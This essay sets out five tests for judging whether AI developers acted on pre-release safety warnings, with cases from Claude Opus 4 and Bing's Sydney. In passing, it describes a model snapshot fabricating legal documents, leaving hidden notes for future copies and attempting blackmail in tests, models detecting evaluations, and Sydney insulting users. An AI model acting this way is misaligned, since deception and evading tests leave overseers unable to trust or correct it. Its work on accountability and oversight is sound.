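# How to tell whether an AI developer acted on a warning found before release

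## What a pre-release warning is and what a developer can do about it

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testing report published with its AI model Claude Opus 4, outside testers at Apollo Research examined an early version of the model and advised against deploying it, either inside the company or outside. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025. One reader responded to Apollo's advice in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* by asking, "What do you do?" One could say that Anthropic took the advice, since it did not release the version Apollo tested, or that it set the advice aside, since it still released a model called Claude Opus 4. Both descriptions fit the events, so choosing between them requires criteria.

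Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their models before offering them to the public. These tests sometimes show that a model deceives people, exceeds its instructions or resists correction. A *pre-release warning* is evidence, found before the public can use a model, that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend and that could cause harm.

### From training to release

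During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called *checkpoints* or *snapshots*, and can test, train further or discard each one. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate patterns in a very large amount of text. Later stages shape its behavior, partly through human feedback and partly through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for outcomes such as completing a task. RL produces many of the faults that testers later find, because a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating.

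Testing runs alongside training. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and finally the release candidates. Its specialists passed their findings to the team doing the later training, who could change the next version. Acting on a warning this early takes little extra work because more training is already planned, so it is hard to give the developer much credit just for doing more training.

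*Outside testers* are organizations other than the developer, such as Apollo, METR (a nonprofit in Berkeley) and the UK AI Security Institute (part of the British government). They test whatever version the developer gives them. If that is an early snapshot, the released model may differ from it in the respect that worried them, and nobody outside the company can tell without a second round of tests. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a *system card* describing its tests, their results and the safeguards. Outsiders who first read about a warning there find out after the developer has decided to release the model.

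A model often does real work before its public release. *Internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can also continue with no release at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use can also produce warnings. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report any concerning autonomous behaviour they see during internal use, such as a model attempting actions nobody authorised, and set a deliberately low bar for reporting. Such an incident is arguably better evidence than a staged test because no researcher wrote the scenario, but by then the model has already had a chance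 to do damage.

A warning can come from the developer's tests on a checkpoint, from an outside tester or from staff who use the model at work, but fewer people can then stop the process. A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which findings require which safeguards, delays or halts. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, one team wrote a report on Claude Opus 4's capabilities and a second team criticised it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the final decision on which safeguards the model needed, with oversight from the board and from a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Apollo's role was advisory. Some people in the industry want the law to play a larger part. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* carried a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario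 Amodei, had called in November 2026 for mandatory outside testing and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities.

A developer that decides to stop must also decide what to stop. In the same month, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, announced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in its own research, and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can do any one of these without the others, so knowing that a developer paused is of little use without knowing what it paused.

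### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers also receive warnings about capability, which are easily confused with warnings about behaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes dangerous capability, which concerns what a model can do, from misalignment, which concerns whether it will behave as intended. A model that could help a user build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it obeys every instruction. Misalignment is a problem even when all the users mean well, for example if the model lies to its developer.

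Developers handle evidence about capability differently from evidence about behaviour. A high capability score by any version of a model is a reason for concern, so Anthropic compiled the scores of every snapshot of Claude Opus 4 into its capability report. Behaviour depends much more on the situation. Researchers typically give a model a goal and some tools, then introduce a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to escape oversight. CSIS calls these stress tests rather than ordinary interactions, and adds that no study has shown a deployed frontier model with a lasting malign objective. A developer who receives a warning about behaviour can therefore answer that the test was artificial, or that a later checkpoint no longer behaves that way. These answers are hard to assess because they are sometimes correct.

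A developer's response may address what a model can do without changing how it behaves. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for its previous model, because it could not rule out that the new model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When it reran biology-related prompts with these safeguards on, they blocked every harmful answer. The safeguards addressed a real concern, but not the one Apollo had raised. Apollo had seen the early snapshot fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, and a filter that looks for help with pathogens would not detect either behaviour.

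The separation is not quite complete. ASL-3 also tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Anthropic cited its security as one reason not to worry about the model copying itself out of the company. Still, a reader who sees "stricter safeguards" in a launch announcement should check which risks those safeguards address.

### Would a developer knowingly release a misaligned model?

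How developers respond to warnings matters partly because a well-known argument about AI risk depends on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before, about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and outperform people at work that confers power.
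2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way, with very large effects.
5. Some of that will grow to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
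6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all the premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it above 10% a year later. The fourth premise requires somebody to deploy the misaligned system, and many people don't see why anyone would.

Carlsmith takes the objection seriously. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep crashing. Safety failures are also expensive. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* goes further, arguing that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense, and that a system that misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. The essay's best example is the self-driving car.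 Cruise and Uber were less careful than Waymo. Cruise lost its licence and then shut down, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Waymo leads the field.

Carlsmith grants much of this. He does not expect companies to release models that visibly misbehave, because such models are not useful. The systems that worry him do well in every test, are plainly valuable, and have a fault that the tests did not reveal. Profit, prestige and fear of a rival give developers reasons to release them. A developer might also suspect the fault but expect it to appear only rarely, or in forms the developer could contain, and any one release may add little to the total risk. In his central case, though, the people who deploy the system do not know about the fault.

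A developer warned before release can't claim not to have known about the fault. Warned releases are therefore probably the best evidence available for testing the objection that developers will repair or hold back a model they know is faulty. But a developer can also train away the visible symptom and leave the fault, producing a model that passes the tests and still misbehaves elsewhere, which is the kind of model Carlsmith originally had in mind.

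Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, argued in 2024 that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to withdraw it. This is plausible even with well-intentioned executives, because a single incident is ambiguous. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a web page that takes a very pessimistic view of AI risk, points out that researchers cannot yet tell how far a model in such an experiment is playing the part of an AI from fiction and how far it is acting strategically. Engineers can therefore conclude each time that the attempt probably wasn't real, and most of the time they may be right.

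Meanwhile the model is useful and competitors are still working. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that because of thin regulation, competition and the large benefits of powerful AI, developers cannot count on being able to wait until they deeply understand early human-level systems before using them. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* treats the knowing deployment of a scheming model (one that covertly works against its developer) as a case to plan for, though it concedes that the developer might at least move far more of its resources to the problem. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, including employees of the two leading companies who feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their accounts are good evidence that some employees expect this, but weaker evidence that executives will do it.

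A developer's own interests also favour caution, which weighs against Shlegeris's view. Carlsmith notes that a developer that releases a misaligned system risks lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation, that unreliable products sell badly, and that executives could be among those harmed. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Caution also does not always cost money immediately. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI, although one day's trading in a newly listed company proves very little.

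How strongly commercial self-interest pushes a developer to fix a fault depends on whether anyone can trace the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay expresses confidence in markets, but it also describes races to the bottom on safety as extremely common wherever companies could push the costs onto others. It contrasts self-driving cars with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and where neither markets nor regulators corrected the companies in time. A model that quietly misleads its users looks closer to social media than to a car crash, where the culprit is obvious, so commercial self-interest is likely to be weakest for the sort of fault that testers like Apollo look for.

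### Heeding and absorption

A developer that receives a warning can discard the checkpoint, train it further, add filters and monitors, limit who gets access, or delay the release. It can also describe the problem frankly in the system card and launch on schedule.

A developer *heeds* a warning when the warning leads it to change what it releases, when, to whom or with what safeguards. It *absorbs* a warning when it acknowledges it but leaves the release and its risk about as they would have been. Both definitions depend on what the developer would have done without the warning, which is hard to judge from outside because a launch delayed by a shortage of computing power looks much like one delayed for safety. Five tests help to separate heeding from absorption using the public record, without requiring knowledge of executives' private motives.

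Absorption need not involve bad faith, or even neglect. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted its submersible with sensors to measure strain in the hull, and cited them when critics said the hull would fail. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, because OceanGate had no rule about which reading should end the dives. The dives continued, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The case shows how a company can collect warnings diligently and change nothing, although the comparison with AI is loaded, since a hull either holds or fails while misbehaviour in a model comes in degrees.

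Retraining is the hardest response to classify. It may remove the cause of the bad behaviour, or it may be a *scenario patch*, a fix that removes the behaviour in the situation where testers found it but leaves the cause in place. The usual check is a *held-out test*, one that the developer did not use or closely imitate when training the model or choosing the fix. Even that can mislead if the model shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it detects that it is being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

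Carlsmith retells a small-scale example from research on simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria then randomised the test conditions to make them harder to detect, and the organisms evolved to hold back reproduction at random, which let some fast ones escape deletion. These organisms were far simpler than a language model and had no awareness of being watched, whereas Claude Opus 4's written reasoning sometimes included the observation that it was probably undergoing safety testing.

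## Five tests for judging a response

Ofria's organisms passed his check and kept the trait he was trying to remove. A developer that retrains a model after a warning can end up in the same position without knowing it, and outsiders know less than the developer does. They have a system card, a launch date, some press reports and perhaps a statement from a tester. Five questions get the most out of that material:

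1. *Link.* Did the developer respond because of the finding?
2. *Difference.* Did the response change the release from what the developer had planned, at some cost?
3. *Breadth.* Does the fix reach the cause of the behaviour, judging by held-out tests?
4. *Confirmation.* Did an outside tester check the version that the developer released?
5. *Persistence.* Does the fix survive the next model and the next deadline?

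These five tests are a synthesis, not an official standard, and other people would probably divide the subject differently. They borrow from accident investigation and medical device regulation, where officials have long had to decide whether a company acted on a warning or only replied to it. Link and difference help establish whether the warning had any effect, while breadth, confirmation and persistence help establish whether the risk fell. These are separate questions because a developer can sincerely change a model in response to a warning without reducing the risk.

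### Link

Developers change checkpoints, filters and launch plans all the time, so some change will follow almost any warning. A reader needs a reason to think the warning caused the change. The best evidence is a dated record, made before launch, in which the developer names the finding, the decision and the person who made it. A system card that mentions the finding in one paragraph and a safeguard in another is much weaker evidence, because the company published it after deciding to release.

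Without a dated record, one can ask whether the response fits the finding. The ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, for example, did not address what Apollo had found. It also helps to know what leads the developer to end the response. If a developer limits access because a model deceives its users, access should widen once the developer has dealt with the deception. If access widens when a new data centre opens instead, the reason for the limit was probably a shortage of chips.

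A developer can act on a warning while also having other reasons for what it does. If it was already inclined to wait a month before release but waits three because of a tester's finding, the extra two months count as a response to the warning.

### Difference

Outsiders can tell what a warning changed only if they know what the developer had planned, and developers rarely publish their plans. Outsiders can partly infer those plans from announced dates, the release terms of the company's previous model, and its safety framework. The comparison would be easy if the framework stated which findings lead to which responses, but most frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and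 the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

Those scores measure documents rather than conduct, and the criteria are debatable. The wording of the frameworks is a more serious problem. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what the company will do or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Because such a promise is hard to break, a developer earns little credit for keeping it.

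The test includes the words "at some cost" because a developer that meant to carry on as planned would not give up revenue, a lead over a rival or a popular feature. Giving up something like this is evidence that the plan changed, but it is not good in itself. A fix that takes an afternoon and works is better than a three-month delay that achieves nothing. When a developer gives up little, this evidence is missing, and the case for its response has to rest more heavily on breadth and confirmation.

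### Breadth

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a *correction*, which removes a fault, from a *corrective action*, which removes its cause so that the fault does not recur. Tartal's FDA training talk for device makers, *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, gives the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Changing the word is a correction, while finding out why nobody caught it and adding a spell-check to slide preparation is a corrective action. A scenario patch is a correction in this sense.

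Device makers must also check that a corrective action works. The FDA's old quality rule required them to verify or validate each one, to ensure that it was effective and did not adversely affect the finished device. The rule that replaced it on 2 February 2026 takes most of its content from ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies. The FDA set out the new rule in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), where it told a commenter that manufacturers must still verify or validate their corrective actions for the same two purposes.

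The requirement to check for side effects applies well to AI. Tartal points out that a spell-check might change words in the presentation that nobody wanted changed. Similarly, training a model not to lie in one kind of test might make it refuse harmless requests or teach it to lie in ways that are harder to detect.

To seriously check the breadth of a fix to an AI model, someone outside the team that made the fix could write new situations, unseen by that team, that share the suspected cause of the bad behaviour but not the original test's setting, tools or wording. The tester then runs the original test and the new ones on the model before and after the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model misbehaved in 40% of runs on both. If the new model misbehaves in 0% of runs on the original test and 35% on the new ones, the fix is a scenario patch. If the figures are 0% and 2%,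 the fix probably changed something more general in the model.

Running the new tests on the old model is important, because tests it already passes can't show improvement. The tests also stop being held out once a developer has used them to choose among, say, three candidate fixes. Evaluation awareness limits the results too, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers usually infer the cause of a model's behaviour rather than observe it, so a good result on breadth is strong evidence but not proof.

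### Confirmation

A developer that tests its own fix has an interest in the result, however honest its staff are, and it chooses which tests to report. Across the field, few results are reported by more than one party. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In about half the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

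These were benchmark scores rather than investigations of deception, and the single report sometimes came from a third party. We therefore can't infer from the study how many safety claims go unchecked, but it suggests that a second measurement would quite often give a different result.

The tester also has to check the same checkpoint, instructions, filters and tools that the public gets, because a change to any of them can change how the model behaves. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, so its results could not show whether Anthropic's later training had worked.

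Device regulation is again stricter. According to the FDA's page of answers for manufacturers, *Quality Management System Regulation*, its investigators have been able since February 2026 to inspect a manufacturer's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. Outside testers of AI models have no such right. They can report how a model behaved in their tests, but usually not what the company's executives knew when they approved the launch.

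### Persistence

Nobody can know on launch day whether a fix will last. A fix made late in training applies only to that model, and the next model, which starts from new pretraining, may develop the same fault. A company can also follow its own rule when it has little deadline pressure, then drop it when a rival is about to release something better.

A simple but slow check is to rerun the held-out tests on each successor model and compare each edition of the company's framework with the previous one. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. If a company does not publish a log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from backsliding.

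FDA procedures include this kind of return visit. For devices that need approval before sale, the agency's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) schedules an inspection about eight to twelve months after approval. Investigators confirm that the manufacturer has completed, or is on course to complete, the commitments it made at approval. After enforcement action, a follow-up inspection covers whether the company carried out its corrective actions and whether they worked.

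In his years of auditing, Tartal questioned how much anyone had investigated the cause of a problem when a company kept listing staff training as the corrective action. An AI developer deserves similar suspicion if one system card after another describes the same misbehaviour and reports that further training has reduced it.

### How accident investigators grade replies

Real responses rarely pass or fail all five tests, so an assessor needs a way to grade those in between. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Like Apollo, it can recommend changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines grades for the replies it receives. Six of them adapt well to AI, although the adaptations in the right-hand column are not the Board's.

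| NTSB status | When the Board assigns it | A parallel for an AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would comply once complete | The developer announces a fix |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has completed the action | The fix is in the released model, and outsiders have checked it |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective by another route | The developer adds effective monitoring instead of retraining |
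| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider | The developer calls the test contrived, and the tester is not convinced |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees, and the Board has no further evidence to offer | The developer launches over the tester's objection |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient refuses, and the Board accepts its reasons | The tester agrees that the test was misleading |

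The Board, not the company, assigns the grade. Even a good plan stays open until somebody carries it out. The Board can accept a refusal if it finds the reasons convincing, for instance because the proposed change would not work or would create new problems. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, has a similar scheme but is stricter about plans, which must include a written timetable for completion to be acceptable.

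The process is slow. In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that sets the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, so a nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control of the plane's pitch. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the manufacturer then made the lock ring a single-use part, so mechanics no longer have to judge whether an old one can be reused. It also warned operators about an unapproved seal and rewrote the assembly instructions. The Board closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. AI developers release new models much faster than that, so a tester working at the Board's pace would still be assessing the developer's reply when the model was obsolete.

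### Five responses that can be empty

Commentators usually say a developer heeded a warning if it withheld a checkpoint, retrained the model, delayed the release, restricted access, or got outside confirmation of a fix, but any of these responses can leave the risk unchanged.

A developer gives up nothing by withholding a checkpoint it never meant to release. Companies save many checkpoints and release very few, so an early snapshot would normally stay unreleased whatever the testers thought of it. Withholding a release candidate is stronger evidence that the developer acted on the warning. Even then, one has to check its replacement, which may have the same fault.

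The developer may have scheduled retraining before the warning arrived. Retraining is also the response most likely to produce a scenario patch by accident, because the obvious training material is the test the model failed.

A delay alone does not show that a developer acted on a warning. The developer might spend three weeks finding the cause of the behaviour, or wait three weeks and ship the same model. Launches also slip for ordinary reasons, and a company would rather attribute the delay to caution. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 and then resumed it. Assessing those pauses requires knowing what changed before the work resumed.

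Restricting access works well against dangerous users, because the developer can vet customers. It works less well when the model itself misbehaves, since vetted customers still get the same model. They may even be more exposed, because a bank or a software company is likely to give a model more authority, over more valuable systems, than a hobbyist would. Developers can also restrict access for other reasons, such as scarce computing power or a wish to please large clients, which is why the limits on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are hard to classify.

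Outside confirmation is the hardest of the five tests to fake, but the tester may have had only a few days or seen a version that the developer later changed. The developer may also have chosen the questions or kept the right to approve what the tester published. A tester's name in a system card therefore isn't enough, and readers need the tester's own account of what it tested and concluded.

### Three weak responses that are sometimes right

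Disclosing a finding and changing nothing usually looks like absorption. Disclosure alone is reasonable when the fault is minor, when every available fix would do more harm than the fault, or when the people reading the disclosure are the ones who can prevent the damage. The NTSB accepted the manufacturer's notice to Otter operators, though it was only a message, because operators could check their own aircraft. A developer might likewise tell its business customers that a model sometimes deletes files without permission, so that they keep backups. The same warning on page 90 of a system card would not protect anyone who doesn't read the card.

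Developers also reject findings as contrived. The blackmail test on Claude Opus 4 is the best-known finding to draw this reply. The reply has merit if the behaviour depends on an artificial feature of the test, but the developer should show that it does by removing the feature, making the situation more realistic and checking whether the behaviour disappears. It can also commit to the prediction that, if the finding is an artefact, the behaviour will not appear in internal use. Under the NTSB's scheme, a refusal is classified as Closed—Reconsidered only when the Board agrees with the reasons. A developer that is the sole judge of its own rebuttal hasn't met that standard, even if it is right.

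A scenario patch is justified as a stopgap. If a model has learned one specific way to disable its monitoring software, the developer should block that route immediately and look for the cause afterwards. Device regulators accept corrections on the same basis, and Tartal notes that a company can make a correction alongside a corrective action. A narrow patch may also be enough when the fault is narrow, for example when the model learned a bad behavior from a single faulty document in its training data. In both cases, the developer should describe the patch as a patch rather than report that it has solved the problem.

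### How far a response should change one's mind

Since every response on both lists has exceptions, no single one settles the matter. What counts is how much more often heeding developers respond in that way than absorbing developers do. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

*odds after the response = odds before × (share of heeding developers who would respond this way ÷ share of absorbing developers who would)*

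The percentages below are invented. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, a 50% chance that the developer is heeding the warning. The developer then discloses the finding in its system card. If 90% of heeding developers and 80% of absorbing developers would do that, the disclosure multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, and the probability rises from 50% to about 53%. The disclosure barely helps the reader tell heeding from absorption, though it may still be admirable and useful to researchers.

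Suppose instead that the developer withholds the release. If 30% of heeding developers and 3% of absorbing ones would do that, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to about 91%. The 3% are companies that shelve a model for an unrelated reason, such as its running costs, just after receiving a warning. Although most heeding developers don't withhold a release, doing so is strong evidence because so few absorbing developers do it.

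A reader can also use these numbers when a developer fails a test. If the developer goes ahead with the release, the probability that it heeded the warning falls only to about 42%, because 70% of heeding developers and 97% of absorbing ones would do the same. If the developer doesn't disclose the warning and the reader learns of it from somebody else, the probability should fall further, to about 33%, because only 10% of heeding developers would fail to disclose, against 20% of absorbing ones. Disclosure therefore raises the probability only slightly, by less than concealment lowers it.

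The 91% is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If a chip shortage is forcing companies to shelve models, the 3% might be 20%, and the probability after a withheld release would be only 60%. The test of link helps here because a dated record tying the decision to the finding makes unrelated reasons less likely. The result also depends on the starting probability. A cynic who gave the developer a one-in-ten chance at the outset would end at about 53%.

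A reader should also avoid counting the same fact twice. A company that withholds a model will normally delay its launch and announce the decision, so the withholding, the delay and the announcement count as one piece of evidence. The calculation covers only whether the developer heeded the warning, and a company could sincerely shelve one model and still train the same fault into the next.

### Absorbing warnings in good faith

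Absorption can happen without executives hiding a problem, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had. They analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining safety margin was large enough, and approved further flights. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Over several years, they came to treat the damage as a known and tolerable feature of the design rather than a sign that it was not working as intended.

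Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules. They reported the damage, reviewed it and documented their reasoning. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, partly because the engineers could not prove the joint would fail.

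The same thing could happen at an AI company. Testers find that a model occasionally deceives people. The company describes this honestly, releases the model, and nothing terrible happens. The next model deceives people slightly more often, and the company compares it with the previous model rather than with the behaviour it originally intended. After a few releases, the standard has become "about as honest as the last one", even though every system card may have been accurate.

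OceanGate had no rule about which strain reading should end its dives. NASA and its contractor started with a clear expectation but later loosened it. A written threshold helps only if it is specific enough for people to notice when somebody changes it. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company can come to interpret such words much more loosely without ever deciding to.

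Vaughan's account benefits from hindsight. Complex machines constantly produce anomalies, most of which turn out to be harmless, and engineers who learn to live with those are doing their jobs. At the time, this can look just like accepting a fatal anomaly as normal. A reader can still check whether anyone investigated the cause, or whether the main argument for safety was that the last few releases had gone well.

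### Are the tests too strict?

A developer could fairly object that no response will ever pass. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the warning. Critics can always ask for a broader held-out test, more access for the outside tester, or more time to see whether the response lasts. If a company can never show that it heeded a warning, the tests are useless, and they may do harm by persuading companies not to try.

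A response doesn't have to pass all five tests in full. Each test provides evidence that can raise or lower confidence. A response that does well on link and difference but hasn't yet been tested for breadth belongs under something like "Open—Acceptable Response", which is a respectable status at launch. The tests should be applied more strictly when the danger is greater. The FDA expects corrective action in proportion to the size of the problem and the risk. Likewise, a model that flatters its users needs less scrutiny than one that sabotages its own monitoring.

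Companies in other industries do meet standards of this kind. During 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, counting each recipient separately. These counts don't give a success rate, because the Board keeps unresolved cases open, often for years, but they show that an outside body can set a demanding standard, judge replies against it and fairly often find them acceptable.

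Much of the missing evidence would also take little work to produce, and none of it requires new research. A developer could record its release plan before the final tests begin and publish it afterwards. It could name the finding that led to each change and give the outside tester the release candidate as well as the early snapshot. It could also let the tester publish its conclusions unedited, though this would risk public criticism.

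Outsiders can apply these tests only to warnings they hear about, so a developer that publishes its findings risks criticism that a secretive rival avoids. Readers who compare companies should allow for that, and should not treat a short list of known warnings as a sign of safety. The tests also miss action taken in private. A company might abandon a dangerous model halfway through training and tell nobody, perhaps for good reasons. If the warning later becomes public but the decision does not, readers should conclude that the company has not shown that it heeded the warning, not that it absorbed it.

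## Warnings overridden before launch: Bing's chatbot in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, and OpenAI released an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after somebody had noticed something wrong with each. Both companies changed their products soon after launch, and outsiders learned of the earlier signs only after those changes. Most of what is known about OpenAI's decision comes from OpenAI. The record on Microsoft is less complete and consists of company posts, users' complaints and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

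### What Bing's early users reported

Microsoft began testing a chat feature, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum asked whether this was a Bing issue.

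Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. The date of the post suggests that they were, because Gupta could hardly have imitated the notorious Bing conversations of February 2023 three months before they happened. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogged about the thread that February, saw the same misbehaviour in the thread and in those conversations.

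Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts. That seems fair, but a company that runs a trial to collect feedback needs somebody to read it, and the representative's reply suggests that Microsoft had no way of passing forum complaints to the people building Bing. If so, Microsoft never noticed this warning and therefore did not absorb it, since absorbing a warning means acknowledging it.

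Microsoft responded in 2023 that the Indian trial had used earlier models and that lessons from it had informed the new Bing. A fault in an old model may well be absent from a new one. Microsoft could have checked by trying Gupta's provocations on the new model before launch, but it has not published such a test.

### What OpenAI reportedly told Microsoft

The more serious warning is also harder to verify. Later in 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft "about the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more". An article carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, used that wording and added that OpenAI had suggested moving more slowly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dated the warning to early 2023, shortly before the launch.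 TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* reported the same warning. All three accounts depend on the *Journal*, so they count as one piece of evidence.

In April 2026 the *New Yorker*, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, described an earlier disagreement over the trial in India. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing there without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had after the article appeared. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, thezvi treated it as confirming an anecdote already in circulation.

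Microsoft's confirmation makes its 2023 answer about "earlier models" look incomplete, because at least part of the trial used the model family Microsoft later launched. This does not show that Gupta was talking to GPT-4.

If these reports are right, OpenAI, which built the model, told Microsoft to slow down, and Microsoft launched anyway. Microsoft could cite two precautions, though nothing ties either to OpenAI's advice. Its president, Brad Smith, said that its researchers had studied possible harms and developed ways to reduce them before the launch, and the new Bing opened as a limited preview with a waiting list. But in its launch announcement, Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. On the test of difference, the most one can say is that the advice may have made Microsoft more cautious in ways outsiders can't see.

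### The launch and the limit on conversations

Microsoft launched the new Bing in early February 2023, and within days users were posting strange exchanges with it. NDTV reported that the chatbot had insisted the year was 2022 and told a user who disagreed that they had "not been a good user". The chatbot also told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had already been testing the chatbot outside the lab, on members of the public in India.

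Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, explaining that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both explanations are plausible given how chatbots work. A language model bases each reply on the text of the conversation so far, so twenty hostile messages affect the next reply unless the conversation is cleared. Microsoft therefore announced a limit of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one answer. According to Mollman, Bing also began declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

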